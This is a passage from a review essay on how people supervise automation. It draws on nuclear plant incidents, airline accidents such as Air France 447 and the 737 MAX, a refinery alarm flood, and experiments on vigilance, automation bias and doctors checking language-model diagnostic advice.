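| 22:34 | A damaged circuit receives power again and a second fire starts | Had just tried to reset a relay, as a normal operating procedure directed |

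The reactor system cooled faster than the 100°F an hour that the plant's licence allowed, and the crew did not realise this during the event or afterwards. They could have stopped the cooling by closing the main steam isolation valves, but the emergency procedure specified only a different set of valves, which had lost power. Operators had learned in the simulator to send someone to close those valves by hand, but the procedure did not include this step either.

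NRC inspectors found that the Robinson crew relied entirely on actions written in the emergency procedures, even though the plant's main procedure, a flow diagram, often left the details to the operators' knowledge. Similar plants commonly used a two-column layout with more explicit steps.

Training had also given the crew a reason not to worry. Two operators told the inspectors that they had expected emergency injection because a main coolant pump had stopped, and they had seen this happen in a simulator exercise. But that exercise began at 50 per cent power, and the plant had been at full power, where losing a pump is less likely to trigger injection. The inspectors found no evidence that anyone had taught the crew the difference.

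The simulator also modeled the seal-cooling valve incorrectly. The real valve closed when its power supply was interrupted, but the simulated one stayed open, so operators had no reason to expect the closure. The seals need either water from the charging pumps or the cooling that this valve controls. The crew reopened the valve six minutes before the charging flow failed. If the valve had still been closed at that point, the seals would have had no cooling, and the NRC's analysts assumed that damage would begin after about 20 minutes without it.

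An alarm for the low tank had come on, but nobody opened its response procedure, which contained the instruction the crew needed to switch to the larger tank by hand. When an operator finally tried to make the switch, he lined up the valves incorrectly. The shift technical advisor noticed, and the operator corrected the mistake.

The second fire had a different cause. More than two hours after the first fire, the crew moved from the emergency procedures to a normal one that assumed an undamaged plant. It included a step for resetting a relay that had disconnected the generator, with no caution to check first that the original fault had gone. An alarm still showed a transformer fault, but the crew did not look up the alarm's response procedure, and the shift manager did not consult the technical staff available on site. Resetting the relay sent power back into equipment the first fire had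 damaged.

The inspectors also criticised how the senior staff ran the control room. The shift manager and the shift technical advisor were both absorbed in working out which emergency level to declare, so neither was watching the plant as a whole. The shift manager called for crew updates so often that the updates interrupted the emergency procedure. The control room supervisor did not know that a spare operator was available, and a battery charger that the crew should have restarted within 30 minutes was off for 39 minutes.

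Some of these problems came from how the shift was staffed. The NRC's *Sample Selections for Reviewing Licensed Operator Examinations and Training* (2010) notes that the plant had its minimum crew and that several members were not in their usual positions. The shift technical advisor had been in the job for about a month. An experienced senior operator who might have helped was leading the fire brigade. The plant's rules assigned the third control room operator to the fire procedure, and his two colleagues at the panels repeatedly told the inspectors that they missed having him to check the readings.

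The plant had also received warnings. Four of the six simulator evaluations that inspectors reviewed from the previous two years criticised crews for poor monitoring or control of the same kinds of readings. In one, a crew had not noticed that steam valves were open. After the fires, the owner gave every crew a week of remedial training. The NRC inspectors judged the training effective, though they had watched only three crews, soon after the event and on exercises designed around it.

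*The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2010* (Lochbaum, 2011), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that the Robinson event repeated nearly all the problems behind Three Mile Island, including bad design, poor maintenance, inadequate operator performance and poor training. The list fits both events but is general enough to fit many others. The danger at Robinson was also much smaller. NRC analysts put the chance of core damage, given what had happened, at 4.2 in 100,000. A closer similarity is that both crews saw the reactor's pressure fall and had an explanation that made the fall seem less serious than it was.

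### Arkansas Nuclear One, 2010

Four weeks later, a much simpler failure occurred at Arkansas Nuclear One, where a reactor was restarting after refuelling. Its true power, calculated from the heat it produced, was about 20 per cent, but the instruments that count neutrons showed about 30 per cent. Technicians were about to correct the instruments. The automatic control system used those readings to move the control rods, so the calibration procedure required an operator to switch the rod controls to manual first.

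In *IN Regarding 2003 Callaway Event*, Beaulieu (2010) circulated a draft NRC notice that quotes an exchange between a technician and an operator. The technician said, "We are ready to place ICS [the integrated control system] to manual." The operator replied, "ICS is in manual," but the rod controls were still on automatic.

When the technicians turned the instrument readings down, the control system reacted as it would to a real drop in power and withdrew the rods for about 38 seconds. The indicated power climbed to 49.55 per cent, rising by at least half a percentage point a second, and the protection system shut the reactor down. The operators had no time to work out why the rods were moving, so they experienced an automation surprise even though the automation worked as designed.

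The usual routine of repeating and confirming spoken orders might have prevented it. But the technician only said he was ready for something to happen, without asking the operator to do it. The operator's reply could have meant that he had just made the switch or that he believed someone had made it earlier. The technician took it as permission to continue. Beaulieu also lists the lack of a pre-job briefing and weak supervision among the causes.

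Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, use this event as an example of a transfer from automatic to manual control that was not properly completed. In fact, the transfer never began, but both people acted as though it had finished. Reading the switch position before starting the calibration would have shown them the mistake, while a more carefully worded conversation might not have if the operator believed the controls were already in manual.

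### Sorting the failures

The table sorts the main failures in these events by what went wrong with the procedure or the communication.

| Failure | Examples |
|---|---|
| The procedure was wrong or missing | Three Mile Island had confusing instructions for a leak. Robinson's procedures gave no alternative when valves lost power and no caution before the relay reset |
| People did not use the procedure | The supervisor at Davis-Besse delayed the cooling step. The Robinson crew did not open the response procedures for important alarms. At Arkansas, nobody switched the rod controls to manual |
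| People followed an instruction without understanding the situation | The crew at Three Mile Island kept the pressurizer from filling while the reactor was losing water. The Robinson crew reset a relay connected to damaged equipment |
| Information did not reach the people who needed it | The warning from Davis-Besse in 1977 did not reach Three Mile Island. Robinson's supervisor did not know that an operator was free. The Arkansas technician did not learn that the rods were on automatic |

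Several failures belong in more than one row. The second fire at Robinson required three failures: the procedure lacked a caution, the crew did not investigate a lit alarm, and the shift manager did not ask for technical advice. An investigator could reasonably record it as a procedure, training or communication problem, so readers should interpret counts of events by category with care. The table also leaves out equipment, which was a major factor in three of the four events. Better instructions would not have made the light at Three Mile Island show the valve's true position, and the five identical sets of buttons at Davis-Besse made a slip likely however well the operator knew the procedure.

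Other cases in the draft notice involve less danger but similar mistakes. At River Bend in Louisiana in 2008, an operator withdrawing control rods read out the wrong target and moved six rods to position 24 instead of the planned position 20. A second operator was checking him but could not easily see the plan on the first operator's lap, so he checked the movements against the number he had just heard. He caught the error during the seventh withdrawal.

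During a shutdown at Callaway in Missouri in 2003, the nuclear reaction stopped by itself because of temperature changes and a build-up of xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. The operators did not insert the control rods for almost two hours afterwards. The problem lay in the plan, which did not mention that the reaction might stop in this way, and in the training just before the shutdown, which had not covered operation below 10 per cent power. An NRC employee objected through the agency's *Non-Concurrence Process* to issuing a notice about the event without establishing when the operators had realized the reaction had stopped, which the employee considered an important detail.

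The NRC has become much better at circulating lessons than the industry was in 1977. Its *Generic Letter No. 85-13* (1985) enclosed the full investigation of the Davis-Besse feedwater failure in the same year the failure occurred. But a warning does not always change what crews do. The NRC (2007) told reactor owners about operators who had failed to control the nuclear reaction as their procedures specified. The River Bend and Arkansas events still followed, though nobody knows how many similar mistakes the warning prevented.

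### When departing from the procedure helped

The crew at Davis-Besse departed from the written rules in small ways that helped them. Running saved time. Leaving the procedure open on the desk let the assistant shift supervisor look for the cause of the valve failure, but for a while nobody was reading out the next step. Delaying the drastic cooling avoided a long clean-up, but it used up time the crew would have needed if the pumps had failed again.

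At Robinson, the crew probably did harm by following the written procedure too closely. They could have closed the main steam isolation valves, which would have ended the cooling much sooner, and the procedure did not forbid it. Supporters of the adaptation view worry about this kind of situation.

The clearest example of a harmful departure happened at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina in November 2011. David Garmon of the NRC described it to the agency's safety advisers, as transcribed in *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 595th Meeting* (2012). A maintenance crew was fastening the lid of a reactor vessel with 64 large studs, using a hydraulic machine to stretch each stud before tightening its nut. The machine's display left its first digit dark until the pressure passed 9,999 pounds. The crew had not used this equipment before and assumed they had to multiply the reading by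 ten, so they applied 1,300 pounds of pressure instead of the required 13,000.

A later check should have caught the mistake. Each stud should have stretched by 41 to 49 thousandths of an inch, but the crew measured 4 or less. They decided that the measuring system must be subtracting the target of 45 from each reading, changed the data sheet to fit this explanation and recorded the readings as acceptable. About twelve people went along with the changes, including supervisors and quality control staff. When the plant restarted, water leaked from under the lid. The operators declared an emergency and shut the reactor down. Every one of the 64 nuts was loose enough to turn by hand or with hand tools.

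A mistaken departure from procedure could be discovered sooner at Davis-Besse than at Brunswick. The Davis-Besse crew was trying to get water into the steam generators, and the gauges would show within minutes whether it had arrived. The Brunswick crew altered the check itself, so their mistake stayed hidden until the reactor was under pressure. Requiring someone outside the crew to approve a change might have helped, but only if that person had examined the crew's explanation. Quality control staff at Brunswick were there to provide that kind of review, but they accepted the explanation the crew gave.

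Familiar explanations also misled people who had not changed any procedure. At Three Mile Island, a known small leak seemed to explain the hot pipe, and at Robinson, a simulator exercise seemed to explain the cooling. By contrast, a crew at Diablo Canyon in California caught an error in August 2009. They were reducing power using a plan they had practised on the simulator, unaware that it was an outdated draft. After two hours, an operator noticed that the plant was not behaving as it had in the simulator and contacted the reactor engineer. The engineer supplied the approved plan before the crew had made any change to the reactor that that plan did not allow.

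## Investigations of automation surprise in aviation and process plants

At Arkansas Nuclear One, the control system responded correctly to a false reading while two people believed it was in manual mode. Several airline accidents unfolded in a similar way, and investigators could time them to the second using flight recorders.

### How a surprise builds up

An automation surprise usually starts before anyone notices it. The automation changes mode or acts on bad data, and the display doesn't show this clearly. The operator keeps working from an outdated understanding of the situation, which becomes less accurate until something noticeable happens, such as an alarm or a sudden movement.

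A mode is a setting that determines what the automation does, such as hold a height or a rate of climb. Modern autopilots have many modes and often switch between them without a command from the pilot. Pilots commonly lose track of the mode because the conditions for switching are complex, according to *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024).

In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings studied automation surprises in airline cockpits and traced them to automation that acts without an immediate instruction, gaps in pilots' knowledge of how it works, and weak feedback about what it is doing. In *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues write that the problems seem to persist, citing four accidents between 2009 and 2019 as examples.

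A Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed on its approach to Amsterdam in February 2009. A faulty height reading put the automatic throttle into the mode it uses just before touchdown, so it cut the power. Meanwhile the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the approach path. The crew had been descending steeply and expected low power, so the throttle's behaviour looked normal at first. The aircraft slowed until it stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

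### Air France 447

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched from "normal law", in which computers prevent a stall, to "alternate law", which lacks this protection.

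The table follows the final report of France's air accident investigator, the BEA, and counts from the autopilot's disconnection at 2:10:05 a.m.

| Seconds | Aircraft and displays | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect, and the aircraft starts to roll | The flying pilot takes control and also pulls the nose up |
| 5 | The stall warning sounds briefly | The other pilot asks, "What is that?", possibly about the warning |
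| 11 | Displayed speeds have fallen sharply | The other pilot says, "we've lost the speeds" |
| 13–20 | The screen lists faults, none of which identifies the speed readings as the cause | The other pilot reads them out in no clear order, then notices the climb and asks the flying pilot to descend |
| 31 | The left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots | The flying pilot has lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft is still climbing |
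| 42 | Guidance bars reappear, set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute | One of the pilots reduces thrust slightly |
| 46 | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds | The flying pilot selects full thrust and pulls the nose up |
| About 61 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots | The flying pilot keeps pulling the nose up |
| 97 | The aircraft is falling, and the stall warning is about to stop | The captain returns, and the co-pilots tell him they have lost control |
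| 263 | The recording ends | |

Airbus and Air France had a written procedure for unreliable airspeed. It relied on pilots to steady the aircraft, recognise that the speed readings were wrong and remember that the procedure existed. In the 2009 accident, the crew recognised the loss of speed readings after about 11 seconds, but neither pilot called for the procedure. BEA's *Accident on 1st June 2009 to the Airbus A330-203* (2012), a slide presentation of the findings, includes this omission in the sequence that led to the accident.

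All three pilots had practised with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, but the exercise included none of the many fault messages that appeared in the real event. The urgent first part of the procedure applied only if the problem "dangerously affected" the flight, a condition crews tended to associate with flying near the ground. In the earlier cases of lost airspeed in cruise that the BEA studied, no crew had carried out this part either.

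The stall warning required a faster response. Designers expected pilots to recognise it, believe it and lower the nose within a few seconds. Yet an airline pilot is unlikely to meet an approaching stall more than a few times in a career. The co-pilots had practised handling one at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. In the earlier events, almost all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant.

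The guidance bars may have made the warning less believable. They show the pilot where to point the nose, and they disappeared when the speed readings became unreliable. When they came back, they were no longer set to hold the cruising altitude, but only a separate mode display showed the change. The BEA thinks the flying pilot probably followed them, perhaps believing they would keep him level. If he had followed the written procedure, he would have switched them off.

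The stall warning was also misleading. When measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning. Lowering the nose, the correct response, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the flying pilot reacted by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. By then the aircraft was probably already beyond recovery.

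The automation does not fully explain the flying pilot's actions. His first pull on the controls is fairly easy to understand as a reaction to shock, but the BEA could not establish why he kept pulling. The readings were wrong for about a minute at most, and keeping pitch and thrust roughly unchanged would have kept the aircraft safe during that time.

The investigation also found that the airline, Airbus and the authorities had relied on the procedure without examining how often crews had failed to apply it. They knew that ice could block the probes and had begun replacing some of them, but they considered the remaining risk under control because a procedure existed and earlier flights had not strayed far from their paths.

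### The two 737 MAX accidents

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs with a new automatic function, MCAS, which adjusted the tailplane to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to a stall.

Van Paassen and colleagues describe the rule that triggered MCAS. MCAS acted when the measured angle between the wing and the oncoming air was high, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. It pushed the nose down for several seconds and repeated this while all three conditions held. In both accidents, a faulty sensor reported a high angle while the aircraft was climbing normally, and MCAS started to push the nose down once the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. The pilots' instruments did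 not show this angle.

Boeing's designers and test pilots expected crews to handle an MCAS failure with an existing checklist for runaway trim, a fault in which the tailplane moves without a command. The checklist's main step is to switch off the electric motor that moves the tailplane. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and respond within a few seconds.

However, the checklist described continuous movement, and MCAS repeatedly stopped and restarted. The faulty sensor had also set off other alarms and instrument errors, so the pilots were already trying to diagnose several problems when MCAS first acted. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that a person who knew how aircraft fly and could see the sensor's reading would have concluded that the sensor was wrong, because an aircraft cannot be stalling throughout a normal climb. MCAS was not programmed with this knowledge,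 and the crews, who had it, could not see the reading.

The Lion Air captain repeatedly countered the movement with a switch on his control column, but the crew never turned the motor off. The Ethiopian crew turned it off, but by then they were flying so fast that they could not wind the tailplane back by hand, and they switched the motor on again. Recognising the fault and taking the main step in the checklist was therefore not always enough to save the aircraft.

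The evening before the Lion Air aircraft crashed, a different crew flew it with a similar fault. They switched off the stabilizer trim motor and landed safely. A third pilot was travelling in their cockpit, which may have helped, though one flight is not enough to tell how much difference an extra person makes.

Boeing later changed MCAS to act only if two sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees, and only once per high-angle event. These changes make the accident sequence less likely whether or not a crew recognises it.

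### Alarm flood at Milford Haven

Pilots on Air France 447 had to pick out the stall warning from other noise. An alert for leaving the assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began. Process plants can produce far more alarms. The usual example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994.

An explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven injured 26 people at 1:23 p.m., more than four hours after lightning disturbed the plant. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists among the failures a control valve that was shut while the control system indicated that it was open. Liquid kept entering a processing column but could not leave through the valve. It eventually overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and a pipe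 there broke.

The valve indication was the reverse of the one at Three Mile Island, where the crew thought an open valve had closed. In both cases, operators could have found the error by comparing what was going into the equipment with what was coming out. At Milford Haven, the control panel graphics lacked the process overview that would have made this comparison easy.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If an operator needs only 20 seconds to read an alarm, check another instrument and decide what to do, two operators sharing the work would need about 46 minutes to deal with them all (275 × 20 ÷ 2 = 2,750 seconds). They could do no more than acknowledge most of the alarms, and could easily miss an important one.

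The Milford Haven accident supports Bainbridge's warning that a mass of alarms confuses people. Removing the less important alarms would have given the operators more time, but it would not have shown them that the valve was shut. HSE also criticised problems that an easier alarm display would not have fixed: inadequate maintenance, a plant change whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

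### What counts as an automation failure

MCAS did what its designers programmed it to do, so on a narrow definition it did not fail. Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson, who have also tested licensed nuclear operators in simulators, argued in 2023 that this definition leaves out too much. They also thought that a definition counting every human misunderstanding of automation as an automation failure was too broad.

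In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke describes three main categories in Skraaning and Jamieson's classification of automation failures. An elementary failure is an isolated fault in the automation, such as a broken component. A systemic failure arises from the way equipment, logic and functions affect one another, as when automation works as designed on false data from another part of the system. The third category is a breakdown in the interaction between people and automation. Skraaning and Jamieson separate human and organisational slips from the challenges that automation causes.

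Randall Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, sees some value in classifying failures. But he argues that the main job of human factors specialists is to specify how the interface conveys the automation's state and behaviour, whether the automation has broken down or is working as designed. The table takes four items from his list of what a crew should know and applies them to the accidents above.

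| What the crew should know | Air France 447 | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| The automation's current state | The guidance bars reappeared in a new mode, which only the mode display identified | No display named MCAS as the cause of the nose-down movement |
| Whether the data are valid | No message reported that the computers had rejected the speed readings | The pilots could not see the faulty angle reading |
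| Whether the aircraft is near a limit | The stall warning was a sound, with no visual signal of its own | The faulty sensor set off a false stall warning |
| How to intervene | No fault message pointed to the airspeed procedure | The runaway trim checklist did not mention MCAS |

Mumaw's approach gives designers specific things to fix, which is its main advantage over a set of categories. But better displays would not have solved every problem in these accidents. The stall warning on Air France 447 was correct and sounded for 54 seconds, and the pilots never mentioned it. The Ethiopian crew needed a way to move the tailplane as well as information about it.

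Cooke objects to leaving human slips out of the classification because the automation's design, or training that doesn't match it, may cause them. She also describes an experiment in which three-person teams operated a simulated drone. When a display failed, teammates worked around it by passing each other the missing information. When a supposedly autonomous teammate, actually played by a person, failed, the others kept repeating their requests or gave up on the target. Some assumed the fault was their own because the AI ought to know the task better. People may therefore find it harder to recognise an AI agent's surprising behaviour as a failure than a blank display.

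Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubts that safety research needs an agreed classification. She warns that the choice of term can affect who is blamed after an accident. "Automation failure" draws attention to the technology and "human performance" to the operator, while the organisation that approved both may be overlooked. She prefers overlapping labels. For example, operators may misunderstand the automation because of both their training and a confusing interface, and an investigator who has to choose one category will hide the other cause.

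Several overlapping categories describe these accidents best, and choosing only one would not help prevent the next accident. The first 737 MAX crash involved a faulty sensor, a control rule that relied on it, displays that did not show the problem, and a checklist that pilots had to connect with unfamiliar symptoms.

### What investigations leave out

Accident investigations are very good at revealing mechanisms that few experimenters would have thought to test, such as a stall warning that stops when the stall gets worse. But even excellent records leave gaps in what investigators know about the people involved. The Air France recorders held 1,300 measurements and two hours of cockpit sound, yet did not store the speed shown on the flying pilot's display. The BEA gives several possible reasons why he kept pulling back on the controls, including stress, turbulence and attention to other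 instruments, and does not choose between them.

Hindsight makes those gaps easy to overlook. Readers of the Air France report already know that the aircraft stalled, so the stall warning stands out to them. The pilots heard it as one of several sounds and had reasons to doubt it. An investigator who knows the outcome can also pick out a missed clue without asking how many similar clues meant nothing on other flights.

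Comparing an accident with uneventful flights can correct some of this. The BEA compared the crash with earlier losses of airspeed indications and concluded that other crews might well have ignored the first, brief stall warning too. That is much stronger evidence of a general weakness than one crew's behaviour. The comparison also shows that crews usually survived these events without applying the procedure, so failing to apply it cannot alone explain the crash. But the sample is incomplete, because crews often reported too little for investigators to reconstruct what they had done.

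The more basic problem, which Dekker raised about accident statistics, is that nobody counts the successes. Suppose one kind of automation surprises crews 100 times and another 100,000 times, and each causes ten accidents. Crews fail to recover from 10 per cent of the surprises in the first case and 0.01 per cent in the second, but the two sets of accident reports could look the same. If the Lion Air aircraft had gone out of service after its second-to-last flight, that crew's success would probably have attracted very little attention.

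Routine inspections don't show how often crews handle problems successfully either. The French authorities carried out about 80 inspections a year at Air France, which operated about 350,000 flights, and crews generally behaved well when they knew an inspector was present. Investigators study some successes, such as the landing of a US Airways jet on the Hudson River in 2009 after a bird strike, but usually because the event was dramatic or the damage severe. A pilot who notices a wrong mode and corrects it a few seconds later rarely files a report.

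Researchers can avoid part of this problem by giving many crews the same surprise. Woltjer and colleagues analysed how 12 airline crews in a Boeing 747 simulator dealt with a sudden change of wind, a subtle autopilot fault and a bird strike. Using the same events for every crew let them compare crews that coped well with those that struggled.

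## Controlled experiments on monitoring automation and checking its advice

During the Second World War, psychologists began staging faults to test whether people noticed them, because Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines on long patrols. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a blank dial with a pointer that moved one small step every second. Now and then it took a double step, and the volunteer watching it had to press a key. The test lasted two hours, with 12 double steps in each half hour.

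Mackworth's volunteer servicemen missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26 per cent in the second. After that they got only slightly worse. Bainbridge based her half-hour limit on this work, but her wording suggests a steeper decline than Mackworth measured. Even in the last half hour, the volunteers caught more than 70 per cent. Mackworth also found that they kept performing almost as well as they had at the start if he told them each time whether they had caught or missed a double step. Supervisors of real automation seldom get such feedback, because a missed fault may go undiscovered for hours.

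### Missed faults and wrong advice

Mackworth's volunteers had no automation to rely on. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave 24 volunteers a computer task modelled on flying. The volunteers had to keep a marker on a target and manage the fuel by hand, while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected most of the faults. They also had to catch the faults it missed.

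The gauges showed 16 faults every ten minutes. For some volunteers, the automation caught the same number throughout the experiment, either 14 or 9. For the rest, it switched between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. Volunteers with constant automation caught about 33 per cent of the faults it missed, while those with varying automation caught about 82 per cent. Volunteers whose automation always caught 9 faults were not noticeably more watchful than those whose automation always caught 14.

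When the researchers removed the other two jobs, people with constant automation caught nearly all the faults it missed. They could do the monitoring but gave it little attention when they had other work. Checking rarely is not always complacent, because someone with two manual jobs may sensibly glance at a dependable gauge only now and then, and will miss some faults between glances. Rare checks are much harder to defend when the automation misses seven faults in 16.

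Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied automation bias in 1999 with 80 students on a simulated flight. Half had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions, and half monitored the gauges without one. The researchers told the students that the computer was very reliable but could be wrong, and that the gauges were always right. When the computer failed to report an event, its users responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without the computer on the same events. When the computer recommended a wrong action, its users followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

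The students had all the information they needed, so a better display of the aircraft's condition would not obviously have helped. Many of them had apparently stopped using the gauges to check the computer. The experiment does not show that they would have been better off overall without the computer, since that depends on how often a computer is right about things that people miss.

### Taking over after a failure

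Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem in 1995. Students made navigation decisions for a car journey with varying help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. The help ranged from none to the program making every decision. Then the program failed and everyone had to decide alone.

The students who had worked with automation took longer over their decisions after the failure. When Endsley and Kiris questioned them about the journey, they knew the basic facts about as well as students who had worked manually, but understood less well what those facts meant. Their understanding was poorest under full automation. One laboratory session is too short for a skill to fade, so the weaker understanding probably caused the delay. A pilot or plant operator who has relied on automation for years might have both weaker understanding and faded skills.

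### The meta-analysis of 2014

Some later experiments found that as the degree of automation increased, routine performance improved but people did worse when they had to take over. Others found no such trade-off. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 of these experiments to test whether the trade-off, known as the lumberjack effect, held across the set.

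Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so the team worked with rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work lowest, and again by how well people performed. They treated two conditions as tied in performance unless the difference was statistically significant. Then they calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, from +1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order.

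Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation. People take over equally well after the two lower degrees and significantly worse after the highest. The three conditions make three pairs. Let C be the number of pairs in which more automation goes with better performance, D the number in which it goes with worse performance, and T the number of ties in performance. If no two conditions have the same degree of automation,

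τ = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T)(C + D)].

Here C = 0, D = 2 and T = 1, so τ = −2/√6, or about −0.82. The team averaged these values across experiments.

| Measure | Experiments with data | Average tau as automation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

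The averages fit the lumberjack effect, but the evidence is stronger for the gain in routine performance than for the loss after a failure. The gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The loss has a p-value of 0.03 on a one-tailed test, which checks only for a change in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The scoring also discards the size of each effect, so a statistically significant delay of half a second counts as much as one of half a minute. A real effect counts as zero if the experiment was too small to detect it.

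Onnasch and colleagues then looked at six experiments in which automation ranged from only gathering and analysing information to also selecting an action. The average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Their explanation was that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, and they advised designers to leave people some part in decisions wherever manual takeover matters.

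That advice is plausible, but the −0.90 figure is weakly supported. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and Onnasch and Manzey had worked on both. The team also found the boundary by searching existing results, which makes a coincidence more likely. An experiment designed in advance to compare the two sides of the boundary would be a fairer test.

A further limitation is that 14 of the 18 experiments used students, and another used air force personnel who were new to the task. Three used experts in realistic simulations of aircraft, drones or air traffic control, and none used plant operators. The only experiment that measured takeover by professional air traffic controllers found no relation between takeover and the degree of automation. The authors saw no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but three experiments were unlikely to reveal such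 a change. Researchers who tested licensed crews in nuclear simulators did not find the lumberjack effect either.

### Doctors checking a language model's advice

People who check a machine's advice must decide in each case whether to believe it. Because they see every case, they cannot miss a fault just by looking away. In many recent experiments on this, doctors receive advice from a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT that answers questions in fluent text.

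*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70 per cent of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

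Reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which advice each doctor had received. The average score was 84.9 per cent with sound advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with sound advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice, a gap of 14.4 points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other half, the gap in correct diagnoses on the cases with errors was about 29 points.

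This gap does not measure how much harm the errors did, because no group worked without advice. On the same assumption, doctors got about 62 per cent of the affected cases right with flawed advice and about 90 per cent with sound advice. If they would have got 70 per cent right unaided, the errors lowered their score by 8 percentage points, and the other 20 points are the benefit they would have gained from sound advice. If their unaided score would have been 85 per cent, the errors lowered it by 23 points.

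Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded what doctors thought before they saw any advice. The 46 participants came from 21 countries and worked in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI system's answers and cited sources, judged whether the sources supported those answers, and could change their own. The researchers planted no errors, so any wrong advice came from the AI system itself.

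The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 decisions the doctor had been right and the system wrong, and the doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of them. Of these 48, doctors gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 decisions where they thought at least one cited source supported the wrong advice, and in 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. These numbers are small, and the doctors judged the support themselves, so a doctor already inclined to believe the answer may have read the sources more generously.

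The study has no group that simply looked at each question twice, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. Its figures are also relevant to Bainbridge's claim that people cannot usefully check a machine that decides better than they do. On the 192 questions that three doctors each rated, the system was right about 88 per cent of the time, so a doctor who copied its answers would probably have scored higher than the average doctor who checked them. But these were exam questions with one agreed answer. In a clinic, a doctor can examine the patient and may have information the system lacks.

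Other experiments found anything from low reliance on AI to a large drop in accuracy when it was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

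*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a small study, mostly of nurses, in which participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported less trust in them on average. The same paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgement rather than on AI advice. Specialists classifying images in their own field may hold firmer opinions. The doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which may have made the advice easier to resist. These experiments differ too much to give a single rate at which people accept a machine's errors.

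### Whether training, warnings and explanations help

In the Pakistani trial, 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune. Every doctor in the trial had the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It is therefore not evidence that training fails, though it is sometimes read that way.

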